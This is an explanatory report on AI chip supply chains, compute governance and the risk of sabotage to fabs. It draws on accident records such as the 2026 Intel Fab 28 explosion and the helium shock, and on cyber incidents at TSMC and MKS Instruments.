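# Sabotage risk to chip fabrication and what it means for compute governance

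## How AI chips are made, and how governments use the supply chain

Modern AI systems run on specialized chips that very few companies can make. Most of the world's advanced AI processors come from the factories, or fabs, of one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a chip. TSMC depends on a small group of toolmakers, and on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for its most advanced printing machines. A long stoppage at TSMC would cut the supply of new AI chips to almost every buyer.

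Sabotage, meaning deliberate disruption of production by cyber or physical means, could cause such a stoppage. This matters beyond the chip industry because governments have begun to regulate AI through the same few firms. Researchers call regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs "compute governance," where "compute" means computing power. Because the supply chain is narrow, regulators have few places to monitor, but a disruption at one of them affects everyone who depends on the chips.

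### From design to data center

Most companies whose names appear on AI chips design them but don't manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest, owns no fabs, and neither do AMD, Google and Amazon, the other big American designers. Google works with the chip company Broadcom on its processors, and Amazon's chip unit gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, an AI research institute. Huawei is the only Chinese company among the five designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database.

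A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and TSMC is the largest. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75 percent of the foundry market, against 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent for the previous quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44 percent in 2026, using a wider definition of the market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. These figures cover all kinds of chips, not just AI chips. For the 3- and 5-nanometer generations, which are the relevant ones here, TSMC has the "vast majority" of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

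TSMC's fab produces wafers of processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon at the heart of finished chips. A processor die also needs fast memory close by. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Three companies make it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. These shares shift quickly. SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier, and Samsung had 21 percent just one quarter earlier. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) attributes Samsung's jump to larger shipments of its latest memory to big technology companies.

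Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory dies into one finished AI chip. TSMC also dominates this step, using a method it calls CoWoS, which places the dies side by side on a thin silicon layer that carries thousands of short connections between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

Engineers call a step like this a chokepoint, meaning that it has few suppliers and no quick substitute. The chokepoint that limits production most has changed from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held production back in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

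Processor wafers limited AI chip production less than packaging and memory did. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went to phones, PCs and networking gear, so the AI chip designers could get more by outbidding other customers. They already made up nearly the whole market for packaging and memory. Epoch AI's estimates of their packaging share for 2025 differ slightly (80 to 85 percent in its explorer, over 90 percent in another analysis), but either figure leaves little capacity to bid for. Spare wafer capacity is shrinking too, since Nvidia's next generation moves to the 3-nanometer process, where capacity is scarce.

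Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centers. Chips usually arrive last because they are the most expensive part and companies don't want them idle while builders finish the data center (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December.

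Policy writers call the AI chips already in data centers installed compute. By May 2026 the world's total AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Roughly three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. A fab stoppage would cut the supply of new chips, but installed chips would keep working.

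### Months on the line

Making the wafer is the slow part. In ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the company breaks the work into a cycle that builds one layer of the chip:

1. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer.
2. They coat it with a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern onto the coating with light.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
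5. Reactive gases etch away the unwanted material.
6. In some layers, a beam of ions changes the electrical properties of the silicon.
7. The fab strips off what is left of the coating.

The wafer then goes through the cycle again for the next layer. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, and TSMC's 3-nanometer process has well over a thousand steps, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*.

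Chip production time is commonly measured in days per layer. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, put the average at 1 to 1.5 days, so a chip with eighty patterned layers would need 80 to 120 days. Wafers spend most of that time waiting, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Queues form because fabs keep their very expensive tools as fully occupied as possible, and lines grow longer as a machine nears its limit. The newsletter SemiAnalysis put production time at about three months for a 5-nanometer wafer and considerably longer at 3 nanometers.

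Because of that delay, fabs hold many unfinished wafers at once. The number equals the rate at which fabs finish wafers multiplied by the time each one takes. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its 3-nanometer target to 165,000 wafers a month. At that rate, if each wafer takes three months, which is probably an underestimate, TSMC would have about half a million unfinished 3-nanometer wafers in its fabs at any moment.

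Fabs run day and night, every day of the year, mainly because their machines cost so much that an idle hour is nearly as expensive as a busy one. Shutdowns also disrupt the clean air, steady temperatures, vacuum and pure chemicals that the process depends on. Engineers then have to bring all of these back within limits, recalibrate the tools and run test wafers before they resume production.

An interruption to production can destroy work as well as delay it. If the power drops while a wafer is in a furnace or an etching chamber, the wafer gets the wrong dose of heat or gas, and engineers often can't undo the step. Wafers waiting between steps can spoil too, because a freshly cleaned surface starts to react with air and moisture. Engineers limit how long wafers can wait, and a long stoppage pushes many of them past that limit. The later in the process a wafer is ruined, the more months of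 work are lost. Customers are affected weeks or months after the stoppage, when the lost wafers would have been finished.

### Machines, engineers and control systems

The five leading suppliers of chipmaking equipment are, in order, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML specializes in lithography and sells two kinds of machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are older and still print most layers, even on advanced chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength to print the finest layers, and only ASML makes them. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. On a new production line, chips reach shops more than a year after the lithography system arrives, according to heise online's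 *Lithography systems*.

Chipmakers still depend on a machine's maker after they buy it. Each new layer has to line up with the one beneath it, and a tiny error can ruin a chip. Measuring machines check the printed patterns, and software uses the results to correct the lithography machine, down to individual exposures. ASML writes that its machines could not make the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without its control software. Its support engineers diagnose machines and carry out preventive maintenance in the field. Maintenance and upgrades brought ASML 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of its total sales of 32.7 billion.

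Maintenance goes on for decades. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. To keep one model from the early 1990s running until at least 2035, the company has had to redesign electronic parts that nobody makes anymore and cope with the retirement of the engineers who knew the machine best. Because fabs depend on this support, governments have leverage over them after the sale as well as before it.

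The computers that run the machines also stay in use for a long time. They form an industrial control system, the set of computers that runs physical equipment by opening valves, holding a furnace at temperature and moving wafers from tool to tool. A fab manager worries first about safety and keeping the line moving, while an office manager worries mostly about secrecy. An office can install a security update overnight and replace its laptops every few years. In a fab, updating a tool's software may mean stopping the tool, getting the toolmaker to approve the new version and proving that the wafers still come out right, so changes come slowly.

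Companies try to keep their office and production networks apart, but the separation is never total because a fab needs orders and process data from the business side. The distinction still helps in reading reports of hacking, since copying files from an office server is a serious theft but does not stop the fab.

### Governing AI through chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the early case for using this supply chain as a policy tool in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that of the three things AI needs, data, algorithms and compute, compute is the easiest to govern. Big data centers are hard to hide, and a seller can withhold a physical chip much more easily than an idea or a file. Regulators can count chips and know how fast each one is, and the supply chain is extremely concentrated. A government could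 use these properties to see who is building large AI systems, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. They also warned that careless compute governance could invade privacy and concentrate power.

That reasoning still holds the field in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe compute as a bounded physical resource whose location and ownership governments can track, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as the points where policy can shape access. The main levers are these:

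- Export controls on chips require companies to get a government license before they sell listed AI chips, or the memory for them, to certain countries.
- Export controls on tools do the same for the machines that make chips, and can cover servicing too.
- Production monitoring means counting AI chips as factories turn them out, so that none disappears before anyone knows it exists.
- Chip tracking and on-chip mechanisms follow chips to their owners and locations, and build features into the hardware that report or limit what it does.
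- Reporting by data centers obliges operators to tell a government how many AI chips they hold and, for large projects, what the chips are doing.

Export controls have gone furthest in practice. The United States restricted HBM sales to China at the end of 2024. Buyers anticipated the restriction, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, though the gap reflects the limits of Chinese industry as well as the controls. ASML reports that the Netherlands extended its licensing rules to more measuring and inspection equipment in January 2025. That November, the European Union began requiring licenses for advanced chipmaking machines, including some DUV systems, in every member state.

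The fullest plan for the other levers is a treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI development. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and put those above 10²² under supervision. To check compliance, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

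Scher and colleagues want to stop the AI race, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead in it, but both plans assume that a few known factories will keep making advanced chips. If a fab stops, policies that control new chips affect fewer chips, while reporting by data centers still covers chips that are already installed.

### Sabotage, accident, theft and legal denial

Accidents, theft, legal denial and sabotage can all disrupt chip supply or help a rival, but they call for very different responses. Accidents, such as earthquakes, power cuts and bad batches of chemicals, are unintended. Theft of designs or manufacturing know-how helps a competitor but leaves the factory working, so it does not reduce the number of chips. In legal denial, a government openly forbids a sale or a service visit under published rules, and can easily reverse the decision. Sabotage is also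 deliberate, but it aims to stop production, and the saboteur usually wants to stay hidden.

These distinctions are less clear in real cases. Criminals who lock a company's computers for ransom want money and may not care whether a fab stops. Malicious software can reach a factory its author never meant to target, which for the factory is closer to an accident. If a government ordered a toolmaker to switch off machines abroad, it might call the order law enforcement while the fab's owner called it sabotage. A contaminated chemical looks the same whether a supplier was careless or somebody tampered with it, and a company that knows the cause may have reasons not to disclose it. The public record could therefore miss some sabotage, and people could also suspect sabotage where there was none.

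No single kind of evidence settles how exposed chipmaking is to sabotage. Accidents and shortages are the best guide to how long a fab takes to recover, because their dates and costs are known. They don't show how likely an attack is, and they could understate or overstate the damage from one. An attacker could target whatever is hardest to replace, but few could damage a whole industrial district as an earthquake can. Cyber incidents at chipmakers show that intruders have got in and that production has sometimes stopped, though many of those intruders were after money or secrets. Attacks on control systems in other industries show that states have damaged physical equipment through software, but the case that this would work against a fab rests on analogy.

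Official statements and draft laws show what governments fear, or what they want others to think they fear. Studies of market concentration measure how much supply depends on one firm or one island, not whether anyone intends to disrupt it. Quantitative models estimate how much computing power a loss of chips would remove, and their results depend heavily on how long the modeler assumes the outage lasts. Strategic arguments are the hardest to test. The best-known example is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A year without an attack is equally consistent with successful deterrence and with nobody having planned an attack.

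## What accidents and shortages show about how long fabs stop

Accidents stop fabs often enough that we can see how long stoppages last and who pays for them. Economists call such an unplanned event a natural experiment because observers can compare output before and after it.

### The explosion at Intel's Fab 28

On October 14, 2026, an explosion at Fab 28, Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and seriously injured a third. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reports that the neck of a gas cylinder blew out while workers were unloading it from a truck. The fire service thinks a technical failure probably caused it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel оценила потери от взрыва на заводе в Кирьят-Гате* (2026). The damage came from a workplace accident rather than the missile strike Intel had feared during the war.

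Two days after the blast, Intel had still not said whether it affected output, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*. The plant's manufacturing process was already short of capacity. Outsiders knew very little until October 29, when Intel released its quarterly results. David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, told investors that the plant had been idle for about two weeks and that he expected production to restart by the end of that week, but he did not guarantee it. Engineers were still checking which wafers on the line they could use.

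News reports put the loss from the accident at either $300 million or $600 million, and both figures are right because they cover different periods. Intel expects to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목* (박, 2026), a Korean report based on Reuters. *Intel shares plunge 23% after weak forecast* (Quasim, 2026) gives the total for both quarters, while Globes gives the fourth quarter alone. Zinsner was talking about revenue, which matches the summary of trend.at's *PC-Geschäft und Fabrikunglück trüben Intel-Ausblick* (2026), but the article itself treats the $300 million as profit.

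The explosion will probably reduce Intel's gross profit by more than its sales. Intel expects a gross margin of 38 percent for the fourth quarter, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, and Zinsner attributed about two points of the decline to the accident, according to 全天候科技's *英特尔暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期* (2026). Without the explosion, Intel would have had a gross margin of about 40 percent on $15.8 billion of sales. It now expects 38 percent on $15.5 billion, the middle of its forecast range. The difference is roughly $430 million of gross profit in one quarter. Profit can fall by more than sales because Intel still pays for the idle plant and for any wafers it has to throw away.

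The closure will still cost Intel money in the first quarter of 2027 because wafers that were partway through the line in mid-October would have become finished chips over the winter. Zinsner called his estimate preliminary, and it could grow if Intel has to scrap more wafers than it expects.

Fab 28 mainly makes server processors on Intel's 10-nanometer process. These are general-purpose chips, not AI processors, but the boom in AI services has raised demand for them too. Intel's data-center revenue rose 78 percent to $7.3 billion in the third quarter, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the business would have done better without the stoppage and shortages of some materials. The third quarter ended before the explosion, so the stoppage can only have hurt later sales. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* describes reduced shipments of server processors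 in both affected quarters.

Intel's shares lost nearly 30 percent in two trading sessions, and AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm fell by up to 6 percent in after-hours trading. Most of this had little to do with the explosion at Kiryat Gat. Intel's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was about $1.6 billion below the roughly $17.1 billion analysts had expected, and the explosion accounts for less than a fifth of that shortfall. Much of the rest comes from a weak market for personal computers.

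### Contaminated chemicals and lost power

A fab can lose as much revenue without closing. On January 19, 2019, TSMC discovered that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats wafers before printing, had contaminated wafers in one of its Taiwanese fabs, and it immediately stopped using the batch. TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* lists an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, about $110 million, from the contamination and a loss of NT$2.6 billion from a computer virus five months earlier.

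That February, TSMC told investors it expected the scrapped wafers to reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million, roughly 7 percent of the sales it had forecast. It planned to make up the wafers in the second quarter, so most of the $550 million was sales delayed by a few months, while the $110 million was the cost of the ruined work. Published figures for different accidents often mix these two measures, so ranking accidents by dollar figures alone can put them in the wrong order.

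In June 2019 a power cut of about 13 minutes also hit the site in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Western Digital and Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) made flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centers. The site took about a month to return to normal. Western Digital estimated that it alone lost about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash, and it took a $145 million charge that quarter.

Even with advance warning, a fab can take weeks to return to normal output. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the local utility told large customers in Austin to shut down. Samsung had time to make its plant safe, but output did not return to normal until around the end of March. Samsung said the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won (about $270 million to $360 million at the time).

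Western Digital and Kioxia had a second accident in February 2022, when contaminated material disrupted flash production at Yokkaichi and Kitakami. Western Digital put the loss at 6.5 exabytes or more and later took charges of about $200 million. Analysts expected flash prices to rise. The two sites are hundreds of kilometers apart, too far for a single fire or power cut to stop both, but they used the same material.

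### Fires and earthquakes

The longest interruption among these cases began on March 19, 2021, when an electrical fault set fire to plating equipment at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's control chips for cars. The fire burned about 600 square meters, around 5 percent of the clean room on that floor, and damaged 23 machines. Smoke and soot spread much further. Renesas restarted production after 29 days and regained its earlier output on June 24, fourteen weeks after the fire.

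Renesas expected to lose about 17 billion yen (some $155 million) in revenue for each month without production. About two thirds of the chips from the damaged line went into cars, and carmakers were already closing assembly lines for lack of chips. Renesas's estimate excludes the carmakers' losses. A car can't be finished if it lacks a chip that costs a few dollars, so for parts like these a chipmaker's accounts may leave out most of the damage.

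Naka took longer to recover from the March 2011 earthquake, which stopped the factory for about three months even though other Japanese companies sent thousands of workers to help with repairs.

A fire at a toolmaker could in principle matter more than one at a fab, since every advanced fab depends on ASML. On January 3, 2022, a fire at ASML's Berlin factory, which makes parts for lithography machines, damaged about 200 of the site's roughly 32,000 square meters. ASML soon resumed making parts for its DUV machines. The harder problem was the area that made wafer clamps, which hold the wafer in place in EUV machines. Within about two weeks, ASML said it could manage the consequences without significantly affecting the number of machines it produced that year. No chipmaker reported a lasting loss. Because the fire damaged so little of the site, it is weak evidence of how ASML would cope with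 losing all of it.

Taiwan's earthquakes are the closest thing to a test of how quickly TSMC's own fabs recover. On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, the island's strongest in 25 years, struck off the east coast. TSMC evacuated some buildings but had more than 70 percent of its tools running again within ten hours. It had fully recovered by the third day, and its EUV machines were not damaged. It scrapped some wafers, estimated its loss after insurance at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million), and expected to make up most of the lost production in the same quarter. Micron, which makes memory in Taiwan, recovered more slowly. Eight days after the earthquake it had not returned to full output, and it expected to lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of a quarter's supply of DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

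The earthquake of January 21, 2025, was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but it struck much closer to TSMC's southern fabs and cost the company more, NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) after insurance. That was still less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue for the quarter, and revenue stayed within the range the company had forecast.

| Event | Cause | Time stopped | Reported cost | Return to normal | Effect on customers |
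|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2019 | Bad batch of photoresist | No general closure | NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million) in losses; about $550 million of revenue, mostly delayed | Lost wafers due the next quarter | Late deliveries |
| Western Digital and Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia), Japan, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | Up to a month, in part | $145 million charge at Western Digital | About a month | About 6 exabytes less flash from Western Digital |
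| Samsung, Texas, February 2021 | Storm and power cut | Several weeks | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) | About six weeks | About 71,000 wafers affected |
| Renesas, Japan, March 2021 | Electrical fire | 29 days | About 17 billion yen ($155 million) of revenue per month stopped | 14 weeks | Worse shortage for carmakers |
| ASML, Berlin, January 2022 | Fire in a parts factory | Part of the site | No figure published | Recovery within the year's production plan | No significant effect on the year's machine output |
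| Western Digital and Kioxia, Japan, February 2022 | Contaminated material | Partial, at two sites | About $200 million at Western Digital | Several weeks | At least 6.5 exabytes less flash from Western Digital |
| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Magnitude 7.2 earthquake | Hours to three days | About NT$3 billion ($90 million) | Three days | Small delays |
| TSMC, Taiwan, January 2025 | Magnitude 6.4 earthquake | Days at most | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) | Days | Revenue still within forecast |
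| Intel, Israel, October 2026 | Gas explosion | About two weeks | About $600 million of revenue over two quarters | Restart expected around November 1 | Fewer server processors into early 2027 |

In every case where the fab itself stopped, production restarted within about a month. Returning to full output took between three days and fourteen weeks, and the cost depended more on how many wafers the plant lost than on how long it was closed. The difference between the bad cases and the mild ones was damage to machines. TSMC's most valuable machines came through a very strong earthquake undamaged, and its fabs were running again within days. Renesas lost 23 machines to a fire that burned a small part of one floor, and it needed more than three months to recover.

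None of these accidents stopped a large share of the world's AI chip production for long. Only the earthquakes at TSMC affected most of it, and the disruptions ended within days. So there is no direct evidence of how the AI industry would behave during, say, a three-month closure at TSMC.

### The helium shock of 2026

Fabs can also run short of supplies such as helium while every machine still works. Fabs blow helium across the back of the wafer during etching to carry heat away, and current processes have no workable substitute. Before 2026, Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas.

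The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. QatarGas, the state-owned gas company, halted production on March 2 because of Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying its customers. The company said further strikes that month did damage that would take years to repair and would cut annual helium exports by 14 percent (Chan 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*).

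Chipmakers have no substitute for helium, but they could keep their full supply after the loss of Qatar's third of world production by paying more than other buyers. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) includes an estimate that chipmaking uses about 24 percent of the world's helium. If the world normally produces 100 units, chipmakers use 24 and everyone else uses 76. Without Qatar's 33 units, 67 remain. If chipmakers still buy their 24, only 43 units are left for hospitals, laboratories, optical fiber makers, rocket companies, party balloon sellers and other buyers, which is 43 percent less than they normally use.

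The result does not depend much on the exact figures. TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026) puts the lost supply at 27 to 30 percent, which would cut other users' supply by 36 to 39 percent. If chipmakers outbid everyone else, they would run short as a group only if the world lost more than 76 percent of its helium. The weakest figure is chipmakers' 24 percent share of helium use, which Epoch AI takes from a single source, but even if they used twice as much, the remaining two thirds of supply would still cover them.

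Chipmakers can outbid other users for helium because it makes up less than 1 percent of the cost of manufacturing a wafer. Even if the price of helium tripled, a wafer would cost less than 2 percent more to make. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Chan that in a shortage suppliers also serve critical users, such as chipmakers and medicine, before others. If hospitals keep their full supply too, the cut for everyone else is deeper than 43 percent.

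World totals don't show how hard it is to get helium to the right place in time. South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, bought about 65 percent of its imported helium from Qatar. Suppliers ship helium as a very cold liquid in special containers that hold it for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. About 200 of these containers, each worth around $1 million, were stuck in the Middle East in March. Kornbluth expected the worst period to come early, while suppliers moved containers to other sources.

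Helium stocks covered that period. The South Korean government had secured about four months of helium for chipmaking, TSMC held more than two months' worth, and Japan's government expected existing stocks to last through early May. Meanwhile, Samsung and SK Hynix signed more long-term contracts, at higher prices, with Linde and Air Products, industrial gas companies that get their helium mainly from the United States.

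Recycling also helped. TSMC's leading fabs recover 80 to 90 percent of the helium they use. A fab that raises its recovery rate from 85 to 90 percent cuts the helium it has to buy from 15 percent of its use to 10 percent. That is a one-third reduction, which can offset a loss as large as Qatar's entire share. However, installing the equipment takes time, and a fab that already recovers most of its helium has less room to improve.

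Helium prices rose less for chipmakers than the most quoted figures suggest. Spot prices, for immediate delivery, had doubled by late March according to Chan, while TrendForce puts the increase at 40 to 100 percent. But spot sales normally account for only about 2 percent of the helium trade, because most buyers have long-term contracts. Prices for the grades chipmakers use rose by more than 5 percent on April 2, according to Taiwanese press reports that TrendForce cites.

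*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the helium shock. TSMC expected no near-term impact on its operations. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected higher costs to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, had predicted this outcome in March, and some of the evidence is only that companies such as UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, reported no problem. But companies tend to tell investors about problems that reduce sales, as Intel did in October.

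In late 2026 the helium supply is still below its prewar level. If QatarGas was right about the damage, 14 percent of Qatar's exports, or about 5 percent of world supply, will be lost for several years. But helium was not among the main troubles in news accounts of Intel's October results. Tan blamed manufacturing capacity and what he called an unprecedented memory crunch. AI servers have taken so much memory that PC makers face shortages and high prices, and Intel expects the PC market to shrink by 12 percent in 2026 and another 10 percent in 2027.

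Energy followed a similar pattern to helium. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by about 20 percent, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 percent. Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas. But TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, around 3 percent of its revenue, so Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs. A physical shortage is a more serious danger than high prices, because a fab cannot store weeks of electricity as it can helium. In a shortage, the outcome would depend on whom the government cut off first, and Epoch AI expected fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose power.

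The helium arithmetic also shows which shortages would hurt AI. Buyers with plenty of money can outbid others for a scarce item, as long as the others use enough of it. AI chip designers took only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers, so they could in principle have kept their supply even if most of that capacity had disappeared. They already took 80 percent or more of advanced packaging, so losing more than about a fifth of that capacity would have cut AI chip output however much they paid. The wafer calculation is optimistic, because other customers have contracts and a fab can't quickly switch from phone chips to AI chips. It also assumes that the surviving capacity can still operate, which may not hold if a stoppage hits most of TSMC at once.

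### How far accidents can stand in for sabotage

Accidents probably understate what a capable saboteur could do, because a saboteur could choose a moment when stocks were low and customers had no alternative. A hidden cause would also slow recovery. TSMC could remove its bad photoresist and resume production because it knew what had gone wrong. If it had suspected tampering, it would also have had to check the next batch, and perhaps every other chemical in the building. Insurance is also less certain for sabotage. TSMC's earthquake losses are net of insurance, but property policies commonly exclude acts of war, so a company that blamed a foreign state might have to bear the whole cost.

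The recovery times in the table also depend on engineers being able to remove the cause, repair the damage and restart without another interruption. That is usually possible after an accident, but an attacker could strike again during the repairs. Stocks protect against one interruption of a certain length, and four months of helium would not have covered two halts in a row. Repeated attacks would become more difficult, however, because each one gives investigators more evidence and makes guards and engineers harder to surprise.

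Nearly every recovery also relied on help from places that weren't damaged. Toolmakers sent engineers and replacement machines to Renesas, South Korea bought American helium, and TSMC made up lost wafers later because the rest of its production was still running. Simultaneous attacks could remove some of this help by tying up the same repair crews and using up the same spare parts. A mild version of this happened in early 2021, when the Texas storm and the Renesas fire came about a month apart during a shortage that had already begun, and carmakers had few other suppliers. Overlapping stoppages can cost more in total than the same stoppages would separately.

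The accident record is a fair guide to how long a single, clumsy act of sabotage would stop a fab. A careful campaign against several sites could stop production for much longer, and the record gives no upper limit.

Publicly reported cases are also a poor sample of ordinary trouble at fabs. Companies tell investors about a stoppage when it is large enough to affect their results, and journalists cover explosions and earthquakes. An overnight tool failure or a scrapped batch of wafers rarely makes the news. The average loss in the publicized cases is therefore well above the usual loss.

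Headlines can overstate how much a disruption affects chip production. Tom's Hardware called the Intel explosion the most devastating fab disruption in recent history. It killed two workers, and Globes described the damage as the worst on record at any Intel factory. But Renesas went without production for twice as long, and bad photoresist at TSMC pushed nearly as much revenue out of a single quarter as Intel expects to lose in two. Chan's helium story ran under a headline about a threat to the chip supply chains behind the AI boom, though experts quoted in the story thought a full-blown crisis unlikely. Ten weeks later, chip production had not measurably changed.

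## Cyber incidents at chipmakers and their suppliers

Hackers broke into at least six companies in or close to the chip industry in 2026, but none of the published accounts describes a stopped fab. Earlier incidents stopped some fabs for a few days to about two weeks. The only incident known to have halted production at TSMC was an accident.

### The virus at TSMC

On the evening of August 3, 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and disabled some of the machines that process wafers. The damage varied by fab. TSMC (2018) reported that about 80 percent of the affected machines were working again by 2 p.m. on August 5 and that it expected to finish the next day. TSMC confirms in the notes to its audited accounts that it did. Manufacturing Dive, a trade news site, reported that the first 80 percent took three days, but by TSMC's dates it took less than two.

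C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told reporters that no hacker had targeted the company, according to Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication. A new machine had arrived from a supplier with the virus already on it, and the virus spread once TSMC connected the machine to its network. Carrier Management faults the supplier for skipping a virus scan, but TSMC's annual report for 2018 blames a mistake by the company's own staff during installation and adds that its firewalls failed to stop the spread. Wei called it "purely our negligence." The virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that had spread worldwide in May 2017. TSMC received no ransom demand.

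TSMC first expected the virus to cut its third-quarter revenue by about 3 percent, and a day later Wei lowered the figure to no more than 2 percent. Three days are 3.3 percent of a 92-day quarter, so the first estimate was close to the revenue TSMC would have lost if every fab had stopped until August 6. Two percent of the $8.5 billion TSMC had forecast is about $170 million, and the company expected to make up the delayed shipments by the end of the year. It finally booked a loss of NT$2,596 million, or about $85 million. That is 1 percent of the forecast revenue, which matches the one-point drop in gross margin it had predicted.

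TSMC lost more to the bad photoresist it found five months later than to the virus. It first estimated the photoresist loss at NT$6,100 million, more than twice the loss from the virus, and later reduced the estimate to NT$3,400 million. A virus that damages no equipment is comparatively easy to recover from, because engineers can clean many computers at once and then restart an intact factory.

### Ransomware at MKS Instruments

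The costliest cyber incident on the chip industry's public record was a ransomware attack on MKS Instruments, an American company that makes vacuum, gas, power and laser components that toolmakers build into chipmaking machines. MKS found the ransomware on February 3, 2023. Ten days later, it told investors that the attack had materially reduced its ability to process orders, ship products and service customers (filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, *2023-02-06 MKS INC Cybersecurity Incident*, 2023). The company had expected about $1 billion of revenue that quarter and estimated that the attack would reduce it by at least $200 million (MKS Instruments, 2023).

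By May the estimate had fallen to about $160 million. MKS Instruments' chief financial officer, Seth Bagshaw, said on the company's earnings call that about $110 million of this was chip-industry revenue and $45 million was from other industrial customers. He expected to recover about 95 percent of the total, most of it within a few months. The rest, about $8 million, was mainly small catalog orders that customers did not place again.

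The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the headline figure. In its first-quarter results, MKS Instruments reported $7 million of direct costs, after recoveries, for investigators, lawyers and restoring its systems. It also paid for factories that stood partly idle, and Bagshaw attributed a 3.7-point drop in gross margin mainly to this. On revenue of $794 million, the idle capacity cost at most $30 million.

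MKS's revenue fell by $291 million from the previous quarter, but the attack caused only part of that drop because chipmakers were already buying less equipment. The company estimated that its chip-industry sales would have fallen by 17 percent without the attack, instead of 38 percent.

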